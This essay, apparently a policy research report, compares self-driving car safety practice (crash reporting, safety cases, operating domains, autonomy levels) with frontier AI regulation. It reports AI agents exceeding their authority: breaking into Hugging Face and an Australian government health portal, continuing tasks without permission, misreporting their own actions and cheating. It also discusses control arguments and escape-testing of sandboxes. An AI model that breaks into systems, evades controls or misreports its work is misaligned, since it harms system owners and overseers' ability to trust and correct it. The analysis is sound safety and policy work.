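| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

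OpenAI's email was better than Cruise's briefings in one respect, because it described in words what the agent had done and offered supporting evidence. But it came late, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

On the public facts, probably none of the three laws would have required OpenAI to report the breach. Nobody was hurt, and no essential service failed. The agent got around a government's controls, but there is no sign that it deceived OpenAI. Even if the incident had qualified under SB 53, the report would have gone to emergency officials in California, not to the people who run the Australian portal. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the report would have been due by 27 August under SB 53, or by 15 August under New York's 72-hour rule.

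Those deadlines would have shortened the second delay, between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but not the first 54 days, because the time allowed starts only when the developer knows about the incident. A car company usually learns of a crash quickly. When a woman is trapped under a robotaxi, firefighters arrive within minutes, and Cruise's own staff were at the scene within 15 minutes. The Medicare breach had no visible victim, and OpenAI found it only by going back through billions of training and evaluation runs after its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

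Crash reporting also benefits from independent witnesses. Cruise could not control what the fire department had seen, what bystanders had filmed or what city officials told the DMV and the press. Any omission was therefore likely to be discovered, and a company that expects this has a reason to be honest. In the Medicare case, the obvious witness was the Australian government, whose server had carried out the agent's instructions, but it did not notice the breach. Its inquiry is examining why. If OpenAI had said nothing, the breach might never have become public.

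SB 53 partly makes up for this by protecting certain employees who report serious dangers and letting the public report incidents. Neither measure helps much if only a few people can search the logs that contain the evidence. Outside auditors with access to those logs would be a closer substitute for the bystander with a phone, though they would have to know what to look for.

A carmaker also knows whom to tell. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, where the message sat unread for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Governments could fix this cheaply by naming a contact point for AI incidents and staffing it around the clock. Developers could be required to notify the owner of any system their agents enter without permission, whatever the damage. Once someone had found such a breach, it would be almost as clear as after a collision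 that the duty applied.

California can suspend a self-driving car company's permit, but SB 53 relies on fines and includes no similar power. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. But that power would not have stopped the agent in the Medicare portal, because OpenAI was using it internally.

Like crash reports without mileage, AI incident reports won't show how many chances there were for an incident to happen. One breach in billions of runs would be a very low rate, but most of those runs may never have connected to the internet or met a barrier worth breaking through. It would be more useful to know how often agents that were refused access tried to get in anyway. Developers could count this from their logs, but none of the three laws requires them to publish it.

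## Standards that frontier AI has borrowed from driving

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A company makes this case before putting the system to that use, whereas a law that requires incident reports applies only after something has gone wrong. Self-driving car companies write safety cases, and some developers of frontier AI have started to do the same. Researchers have also proposed operating domains for general models, and scales that rate AI systems by level as SAE International rates cars.

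These ideas could be the most direct evidence that work on cars helps with more capable AI, but only if they originated in that work, and driving had itself borrowed from older industries.

| Idea | Before self-driving cars | What driving added |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | British nuclear industry from 1965, then oil, rail and defence | Versions for software that learns from data, and a standard for cars with no driver |
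| Operating domain | Limits on the conditions in which an aircraft may fly | The term, and the habit of listing roads, weather and speeds |
| Levels of autonomy | A ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea vehicles, from 1978 | The six SAE levels, which AI researchers took as their model |

### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars will not pass a school bus while the bus's red lights are flashing. It argues that a car could pass the bus in only three ways: by failing to recognise the bus and its lights, by recognising them but not stopping, or by stopping but moving off too soon. If each is rare enough, the claim follows. The evidence is a set of test results, including one test in which the software recognised the lights in 2,997 of 3,000 recordings.

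A reviewer can challenge the evidence if, for example, all the recordings come from dry days. Missing one stopped bus in 1,000 may also be too often if the fleet meets 500 a day, because it would miss one every two days on average.

The reviewer can also challenge the argument. The company's list of three ways leaves out remote assistance staff, who can tell a waiting car to go, as happened in Austin in January 2026. The claim would still be false even if the software passed every test. The main reason for writing the argument down is that nobody would find this gap by reading test results.

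A safety case also has a scope, such as one version of the software in one city, and the company has not argued that the software is safe outside that scope.

### From Windscale to robotaxis

British nuclear operators adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of a wider change in regulation. Instead of checking whether operators followed detailed rules, regulators began to set goals and ask operators to show how they met them, because detailed rules tend to lag behind a fast-changing technology. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

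A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, accept that these can become a paper exercise. They also note that critics have pointed to a lack of robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation.

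Self-driving cars needed a new approach to safety because the existing standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, deals mainly with components that break or contain errors. A self-driving car can be dangerous even when every component works as designed, as Uber's was in Tempe when its software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. Uber published a framework for a safety case in 2019, the year after that crash.

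UL 4600, a voluntary standard from the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories, followed in 2020. Koopman led the drafting. The standard requires a company to write a safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision, and to have that case independently assessed. It lists many topics that the safety case has to address, including maintenance, mapping errors and unusual road users, but the company can choose its own methods for addressing them. It sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles.

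UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds once the cars are in service. For the school-bus claim, a sensible indicator is how many stopped buses the cars pass per thousand they meet. If this rate is higher than the rate assumed in the safety case, the company has to reconsider its argument, even if nobody has been hurt.

Waymo described its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023). The top claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. To support it, Waymo considers hazards from the car's design (such as a failed sensor), its behavior in traffic, and the running of the service. Waymo then judges the credibility of the argument and the evidence separately. It has published this method but not the full safety case, which would include the thresholds and results for each release. Outsiders therefore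 can't check its reasons for approving a particular update, though they can check its crash record.

The clearest example of a safety case changing a release in driving is Aurora, a self-driving lorry company. Aurora had planned to start driverless deliveries in Texas by the end of 2024. That October it postponed the launch to April 2025 because it had not finished the validation work for its safety case. Aurora was judging its own work, but the delay was public and costly for a company with little revenue. A few weeks after the launch, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the lorries' manufacturer, though Aurora maintained that its safety case didn't require one.

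Waymo's record is less favorable to safety cases. The company reviews each release before approving it, yet its August 2025 release still contained the school-bus fault. A safety case can cover only the interactions its writers think of.

### Arguing that a model is too weak to do harm

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe what a safety case for a general model might contain. They cite Waymo's paper as evidence that companies already write safety cases for self-driving cars, but take their definition of a safety case from British defence. In their illustrative sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is at least one in ten million.

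Ordinary use could not establish that, because by the rule of three the developer would need 30 million years without such an event. The sketch relies instead on an inability argument, that the model could not cause that much harm even if it tried. Experts identify the capabilities that a catastrophe would require, and tests show that the model lacks them. The sketch allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and for some further training. If the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new safety case.

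An inability argument, which holds that a model is too weak to cause serious harm, fails once the model gains that ability. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute started a programme to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed. It considered capability tests sufficient for models at the time, which could not pose risks such as irreversible loss of control. By August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The developer of such a model can no longer argue that the model is too weak to do serious damage by hacking, and must argue instead that its safeguards would hold or that the model would not try to cause such damage.

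AISI researchers have since written a template for the inability argument in cybersecurity and a sketch of a control argument. A control argument is meant to show that safeguards would stop a model from causing harm even if it tried. A well-motivated team plays the hostile model, and the team's failure to break the safeguards counts as evidence. Because that evidence depends on how good the team is, AISI also wanted a positive argument that the search for failures was reliable.

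AISI called experience with less capable models helpful but insufficient preparation for more capable ones. It expected many lessons to transfer, but not enough to rely on, because many details would differ. Those earlier models were also general-purpose, so they were closer to the more capable models than a self-driving car is.

Habli and colleagues at the University of York discuss driving more directly. Their BIG argument (short for "balanced, integrated and grounded") joins four smaller arguments into one safety case. Such a case could cover, for example, a driverless car that has a pedestrian detector and also uses a general model to interpret unusual scenes.

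| Part of the BIG argument | What it would cover for this car |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Who bears the risk, who benefits, and whether affected people accept the trade-off |
| System safety | Whether the whole car stays safe when one of the models is wrong |
| Purpose-specific model | Whether the detector's training and test data include enough kinds of pedestrian |
| General-purpose model | What the general model can do, and how well its guardrails work |

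The York group had already developed methods for the second and third parts that apply to autonomous systems such as cars. This is probably the strongest case of driving work carrying over to frontier AI, though only on paper. Habli and colleagues want developers to stop judging a model's dangerous capabilities without considering where people will use it. They point out that a model's knowledge of pathogens does no harm by itself, since someone also needs the intention and resources to use it.

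That is right about a model that answers questions, but less convincing for an agent that can act. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any customer had used them, so the laboratory was already an operational context and needed a safety case too.

### Borrowing the form without the method

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), all at York, conclude that alignment researchers have adopted the name and format of safety cases but little of the practice behind them. They point out that alignment researchers justify safety cases by citing their success in other industries. That success is no reason to expect the new version to work if it leaves out what those industries do.

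Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of safety work. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and tests are one check on those choices. Much alignment work starts with a finished model and argues that it is safe to release because testers could not find anything wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues say that no other safety-critical industry would accept this.

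They also find more specific mistakes. One published template places evidence directly beneath the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. A safety case is meant to explain why the evidence is enough, but the reader cannot tell why these test results are. An influential paper recommends that reviewers also read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Britain's defence ministry had already considered and rejected risk cases, and their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them.

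This last criticism is weaker than the others. Arguing the other side is a reasonable way to guard against the complacency that ruined the Nimrod safety case, whatever the ministry decided. The criticism of timing is harder to answer.

Feakins and colleagues propose to bring in the missing practices:

- Begin with a list of hazards, and keep a log of what the developer has done about each one.
- Try to remove a hazard before trying to reduce it, for instance by changing the training data before adding filters.
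- Record the risk that remains, and name a person who is responsible for accepting it.
- Continue the safety case from the first design decisions until the model goes out of service.
- Agree industry standards for how much protection each hazard needs.

One proposal for frontier AI is to borrow the integrity levels used for cars. ISO 26262 gives each hazard a level based on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. Higher levels require stricter engineering. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels look similar, but Anthropic modelled them on biosafety levels for laboratories, and they apply to whole models. An integrity level for each hazard would be more precise but harder to assign. Engineers know roughly how often cars brake in the rain, but nobody has comparable figures for how often a model might try to deceive its developer.

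The proposals are least convincing on extreme risks. British safety law asks companies to reduce a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of human extinction would seem to be infinite, so even a tiny chance of it would dominate the assessment. They think the British principle eases this problem, but it doesn't ease it much. If the harm is infinite, no precaution costs too much, and the developer may never release anything. To avoid that result, someone still has to choose a finite value for the harm.

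Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts the whole approach. He argues that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that doing a safety case properly includes collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, although little research has tested this. Practitioners' approval may be weak evidence, since those who prepared the Nimrod's safety case might also have considered safety cases effective in 2005.

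### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) describes the most concrete use of safety cases in frontier AI. OpenAI says that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and compares them with those in aviation and nuclear power, not with those for cars. It doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of those two industries, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

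Under OpenAI's proposed principles for training frontier AI, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. A veto like this could have mattered at Cruise, where safety staff asked about taking the cars off the road and two executives decided against it.

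OpenAI's guidelines also cover evidence. Developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a threshold at which this blocks the run. They should also keep records of what agents did that no one can alter. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. Feakins and colleagues had complained of safety cases that covered deployment and neglected training. OpenAI started with training, and in November its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews for research, internal use and public release.

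The blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, but wanted an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard had prevented it. He also thought that following all the guidelines would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. This fits the distinction Buhl and colleagues draw between a safety case and a checklist, since a developer can complete every item on a checklist without showing that the items together make the system safe enough.

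Independent review has started on a small scale. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it says complements its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward the models for subverting their developer.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
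4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

These claims are specific enough that Apollo could find one of them false. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi objects that the assessors do not have the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised.

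In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty about its own actions and of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised. Ordinary pre-release testing would have been enough to produce these results, and the published accounts don't show that safety cases led to the decision. In August, OpenAI had also held back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence of alignment. That followed the logic of a safety case, in which a system counts as unsafe until someone shows otherwise, but it came before OpenAI's guidelines.

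*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job that runs AI agents. The company also said that its new requirements, including safety cases, were slowing its releases. This is the best evidence so far that safety cases have changed a frontier developer's behavior, but it is the company's own account and does not separate the effect of safety cases from that of stricter tests. There seems to be no public example, in driving or in frontier AI, of a reviewer stopping a release by rejecting a finished safety case.

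Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that every developer should have to prove that its safeguards are adequate before a model crosses a set capability threshold. Their proposal leaves open who would enforce this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### An operating domain for a general model

The scope of a safety case is easy to state for a self-driving car because the car has an operating domain. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security company Trail of Bits, proposed that developers define an operating domain for general models too. She argued that nobody can assess a system's risks without knowing the conditions in which people will use it. The same model may suggest library books or doses of medicine, but these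 uses have different hazards and need different tests.

The idea of a design domain came from driving, and AISI listed it among the structured methods available for AI safety. No leading developer appears to have published a design domain for a general model. Buhl and colleagues expect that frontier models will often be widely used by people who can ask for almost anything. A design domain that covered all of that use would exclude very little.

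Developers publish usage policies that forbid purposes such as making weapons. These policies are instructions to the user, like the warning in a Tesla manual to watch the road, whereas Waymo's software will not plan a trip outside the mapped area. Waymo can enforce that limit because a driverless car can measure where it is, while a chatbot has no reliable way to tell whether someone asking about a poison is a pharmacist or a murderer.

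Limits on access are easier to enforce than limits on purpose. OpenAI says it now trains frontier models with no live connection to the internet, using sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers. It tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to get out. This works like a self-driving car's operating domain, though OpenAI doesn't call it that, because engineers state where the system may act and separate software keeps it there. The restriction followed the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI probably learned it from its own incident rather than from cars.

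A limited domain also becomes harder to keep once the model goes on sale. Customers want agents that can use the internet, and each new tool widens the domain. Waymo can test on a new city's streets before adding that city, but a customer can connect an agent to a new database in an afternoon without the developer knowing.

### Levels for general AI and for agents

The SAE levels have had more influence on law than either of the other ideas. NHTSA's reporting order and California's permit system both treat Level 2 differently from higher levels. But a car's level depends on what its maker says the human must do, so a company can avoid stricter rules by describing its product as Level 2. Tesla told California's regulators that its Full Self-Driving software was Level 2, and customers used it on public roads without Tesla needing a permit for self-driving tests.

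The numbers also suggest that a company should work up from Level 2 to Level 5, even though Level 3 may be harder to make safe than Level 4. This is because people can look away at Level 3 but must take over again when prompted. Koopman has proposed dropping the numbers and sorting cars by the human's job, with separate categories for assistance, supervised automation, autonomous operation and testing.

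Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the SAE levels as an explicit model in *Levels of AGI* (2023). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is another name for general AI.) They hoped that their scale would give people a common language for comparing models and risks, as the SAE levels had for cars. Their levels measure performance against skilled adults:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
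| 0, No AI | None |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2, Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3, Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults |
| 4, Virtuoso | Better than 99% |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A system gets one rating for narrow tasks and another for general ability. In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging on the general scale.

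"Levels of AGI" avoids one fault of the SAE levels by rating autonomy separately from performance, on a scale that runs from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent. A very capable model can still serve as a tool if its designers choose. The performance scale is flawed because a rating depends on which tasks the testers choose, and a model can be superhuman at mathematics but poor at following its instructions.

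Two papers from 2025 sort AI agents into levels of autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank agents by how much control people give up to the software, and argue that nobody should build agents at the highest level. Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role, an approach close to the one Koopman recommends for cars.

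| User's role | How the work is divided | Closest arrangement in driving |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs, and the agent helps on request | Cruise control |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work, and either can take over | None |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's advice | None |
| Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or the step is risky | Remote assistance |
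| Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can watch or stop it | A driverless taxi with a stop button |

Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify the level at which an agent may operate. This would remove the incentive Tesla had, because the developer would no longer choose its own label. A carmaker decides what its driver must do, but the user of a coding agent can often switch from approver to observer with one click by turning off approval requests. A certificate would therefore have to apply to a particular set of permissions rather than to the agent as a product.

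Developers and journalists now use the language of levels freely, but it is hard to find a release that any of these scales has changed. Like the SAE levels, the scales also record how a system is meant to behave rather than how it actually behaves. According to an account quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.1 Astra continued with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe, so a user who thought he was its approver would in fact have been an observer.

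## Whether driving is a step on the way to general AI

Lessons from self-driving cars can help with general AI only if they arrive before people need them, and they may come too late. By late 2026, general-purpose agents were breaking into computer networks while driverless cars still had trouble with traffic cones. Several well-known forecasts rely on AI mastering driving first, which would give society some years to apply the lessons. That order may seem obvious because driving is one task and general AI has to do a great many.

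### Driving as a lower bound

In 2019, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that slow progress in driving meant general AI was a long way off. People can drive, so an AI with every human ability cannot arrive before one that can drive. Brooks took his date for driving from Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project before running Aurora. Urmson had said that driverless cars would join the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years", or by 2049 to 2069. Respondents to one survey that Brooks cited expected general AI around 2050, at the early end of that range. Brooks thought driving was much easier than general AI, and had started giving 2300 as his own date for general AI.

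The argument depends on when AI can first drive wherever a person can, and Urmson's range may refer to something else. A reader commented that Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by 30 to 50 years of phasing in. Brooks replied that the early services would cover only limited areas, which proved correct. But phasing in also depends on how quickly people replace their cars, which needn't delay general AI.

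The bound also implies that if general AI arrived in 2035, it could drive in 2035, and Urmson would turn out to have been too pessimistic. His forecast is therefore weak evidence about general AI unless he had allowed for the chance that general AI would come first and do the driving. An AI system can also be dangerous without having every human ability, so Brooks's bound does not apply to a system that can carry out a cyberattack but cannot drive.

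Brooks was right about cars in the short term. Elon Musk had predicted that by 2020 a million Teslas would be so reliable that nobody needed to pay attention. Brooks predicted that at the end of 2020 the public would not be able to hail and pay for a Tesla taxi on ordinary streets without a safety driver. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that even in late July 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had driven only 380,000 miles unsupervised.

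### Canaries

In 2020, Etzioni proposed looking for warning signs of general AI, which he called canaries after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. He listed four:

- AI that formulates its own learning problems;
- self-driving cars that drive as well as people;
- AI doctors that can do the whole of a doctor's job;
- assistants that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

He wrote that once a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide which lines AI must not cross.

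*Response to Oren Etzioni*, a forum post that reprints his article with a reply to each part, mostly accepts his "canaries" as warning signs but not his claim that they would leave ample time to prepare. Etzioni had introduced them as signs that superintelligence was "around the corner", so by his own account they would come late. The post, written as COVID-19 was spreading, compares his advice to withholding money for pandemic preparation until a local epidemic has started. A commenter added that researchers need to know early which kinds of AI can be made safe, because that knowledge is useful only while they can still choose between them.

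Etzioni did not estimate how long preparation would take, but the regulation of self-driving cars suggests that it can take a long time. Uber's self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, and NHTSA began requiring crash reports in 2021. In 2026, eight years after her death, the agency was still planning to make that modest requirement permanent, even though the failures of self-driving cars are easy to see.

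Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, replied more hopefully that if practical self-driving cars and AI doctors require limited versions of AI safety, some of the preparation would already be done when the warning came.

### The march of nines

In 2024, Andrej Karpathy, who had led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, offered self-driving as a case study for general AI. He gave his best-known version of the comparison in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). Around 2014, an early Waymo drove him around Palo Alto without a mistake, and he thought the technology was very close. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix about six years later.

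Karpathy explains this gap as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine. Reaching 99% takes as much work again, and so does reaching 99.9%. Over 10,000 attempts, going from 90% to 99% prevents 900 failures, but going from 99% to 99.9% prevents only 90, so each round of work produces a smaller visible improvement than the last.

Karpathy estimated that Tesla had gained two or three nines of reliability in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. Suppose an AI agent succeeds at 90% of its tasks and a job requires 99.999%. The agent needs four more nines, which would take about seven to ten years at Tesla's pace. Karpathy called his own forecast of a decade an intuition from about 15 years of watching other people's predictions fail. He said that driving had influenced the forecast, but he did not calculate it this way.

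Patel doubted that progress in other fields would be as slow. Self-driving companies had spent much of their time getting software to see reliably and show some common sense, and language models now have a good deal of both. Using such a model in a new field might be more like taking a self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Running another copy of a model is also far cheaper than building another car.

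Karpathy conceded the point about cost and said anything purely digital is vastly easier to change than the physical world. He was less sure how much common sense the models provide. He also argued that production software resembles driving because one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data, and that software engineering is far broader than driving.

The march of nines explains well why products take so long, but it is a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous, because an attacker can tolerate failure. Suppose an agent can break into one in ten servers of a certain kind. No company would rely on an agent with that success rate for routine work. But if the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries it on 22 such servers has about a 90% chance of getting into at least one. OpenAI's agent got into Australia's Medicare portal after failing at another agency.

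### Cars and agents in late 2026

Waymo grew from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, Claire Yubin Oh reported for Sherwood News. By November it ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, or 13 according to CNN. A recall that month covered its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

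Tesla's robotaxis run around the clock in eight cities in Texas and Florida, but those in the San Francisco area still have human supervisors, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). In China, Baidu's Apollo Go covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter of 2026, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026).

| Service | Where it operates | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 15 US metropolitan areas | 4,488 vehicles |
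| Tesla | Eight cities in Texas and Florida, plus a supervised service around San Francisco | 1,507 vehicles registered in Texas, not all necessarily carrying passengers |
| Apollo Go | 30 cities, some only for testing; no driver in Shenzhen and Dubai | About 2.6 million km a week |

The Texas figure comes from Teslarati. In December, Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles but didn't say whether they included supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

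These services still drive far fewer miles than people do. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, estimates that Waymo's cars drove about six million driverless miles a week in late November. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for about one mile in 10,000.

Waymo also still expands city by city. It serves 24 square miles of Las Vegas and hopes to carry its first riders in Toronto in 2028. It began driving on California's freeways in November 2025 and lost permission a year later (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). In one of two recalls that November, Waymo updated how its cars respond to police directing traffic. One of its cars had followed an officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

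General-purpose agents had meanwhile taken on a much wider range of work. By METR's rough estimate, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the software tasks that take a person about 11 hours. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. They were also unreliable and sometimes cheated. Both technologies were still being developed, but the agents had advanced this far before self-driving cars were finished.

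Brooks's forecasts about cars have held up better than what he inferred from them. Nobody has built an AI that can drive anywhere a person can, so his lower bound still literally holds. But it was no help in predicting agents that can do a day's programming, or attack a company, without being able to drive.

Etzioni's "canary" milestones can be partly reached. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the city streets they serve, yet California considers them an imminent hazard on its freeways. The conversation milestone was reached sooner. In 2020, Etzioni told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy wouldn't fit in his carry-on bag because it was too large, and Alexa couldn't advise him. Chatbots now handle such questions easily. If that was a warning, some of the ample time that was supposed to follow it has already passed.

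A more careful way to choose warning signs might have helped. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) proposes asking experts to identify milestones and graph how they depend on one another. A driving milestone would then count as a warning only if experts could name an ability that both driving and general AI need. Etzioni named no ability that would have forced driving to come before fluent conversation.

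Karpathy's account of driving has held up best, since Waymo's trouble with freeways is the kind of slow work he described. His comparison of coding agents to elementary-school students quickly became outdated, at least for security work, but a year is too short to test a ten-year forecast.

The order may even be the reverse of what Brooks assumed. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context" (WFTV, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026). If the last few nines of reliability depend on understanding things like why a police car is weaving slowly across three lanes, cars may need something close to general AI to reach them. Brooks was unsure whether driving everywhere would take full general AI.

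Whether driving is a step toward general AI matters less for the preparation argument than it may seem, because many lessons come from failures and don't require AI to have mastered driving. Engineers learned about complacency from Uber's 2018 crash, and regulators learned about disclosure from Cruise's 2023 crash. Lessons that need enormous mileage, such as how to demonstrate a low death rate, are the most likely to come too late.

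### Horses, cars and learned drivers

Even lessons learned in time may apply only to a technology that has since been replaced. In the 1890s, New York had more than 100,000 working horses. Their manure spread disease, and the city paid for carts to haul it away. Planners who wanted the city to keep growing had good reason to look for better ways to remove the manure. Then cars replaced horses, and the planners' work became irrelevant. Collisions remained a problem, but methods for controlling runaway horses contributed little to the development of airbags and traffic lights.

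Safety research could lose its value if the problem it addresses disappears along with the technology that caused it, or if the problem survives but the old solution stops working. Much of this research assumes that developers train a system before releasing it, or that a system learns by maximizing a reward. If future AI works differently, methods that depend on those assumptions could become obsolete.

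The example is a little too pessimistic, because some lessons from horse traffic survived. Drivers still kept to one side of the road, and courts still expected them to take reasonable care. These rules were needed because people shared the street, whatever powered their vehicles.

Self-driving cars have since gone through a smaller change, as some companies replaced hand-built stages with large learned models. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, Tesla uses what it calls an "end-to-end neural network" trained on video of human driving. Whether a safety method still works after that change depends on which parts of the car it needs.

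| Method | What it needs | With a single learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's repair, which kept an object's history when its label changed | Separate labels and tracks | No such part to repair; engineers have to retrain the model |
| Testing whether perception recognises a school bus | A perception stage with its own output | Impossible unless the model also reports what it detects |
| The RSS safe-distance rule | A measurement of gap and speed | Still works if the car measures them separately |
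| An operating domain | The car's location and the weather | Still works |
| Crash reports and rates | Crashes and mileage | Still work |

The methods that still work don't look inside the driving software. They limit where it may go, check what it does or count the results. This fits the preference in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* for evidence that doesn't depend on a system's internal design. But these methods are less useful for diagnosis. NHTSA can count a learned driver's crashes as easily as it counted Cruise's, but engineers may find them much harder to explain. Learning from human video also brings back the brake-light problem, in which a network copies something that merely accompanies good driving.

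Baidu's Apollo World, a driving simulator launched in November 2026, is a learned model that generates camera and lidar data for other driving software. It can produce up to 100,000 km of driving a day. Apollo Go's real cars already cover about 370,000 km a day, so the simulator's advantage is that engineers can choose what happens in it. But a learned simulator, like a learned driver, may be wrong about rare events if it hasn't seen enough of them.

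### Where to put effort

Krakovna found little competition between near-term and long-term safety work for money or staff, but individual researchers and funders still have to choose where to put their time and money. The best choice depends on how soon general AI arrives and how long the work stays useful. For example, a national system for investigating AI incidents, modelled on crash investigation and started today, might take eight years to set up and then remain useful indefinitely. A detector for cheating by today's language models, also started today, might be ready in two years and obsolete after seven.

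| Project | If general AI arrives in 4 years | If it arrives in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Incident investigation system | Not ready | In place |
| Cheating detector | In place | Obsolete |

If general AI is near, there is little reason to start new research on cars to prepare for it. Most of what could help in time is already in crash reports and recall filings, so it would be more useful to apply it. A funder could pay crash investigators to study AI incidents, or pay researchers to measure how often people approve harmful commands planted among an agent's requests. Either project could produce results within a year or two.

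Driving is more useful as preparation if general AI is far away. Researchers would have time to see whether crash reporting leads to better designs, whether outside assessors catch faults in safety cases, and whether courts make companies plan for inattentive users. There would also be time to train people in these jobs. But the technology is more likely to change over a longer period, so funders should favour institutions and ways of measuring harm over repairs to particular software.

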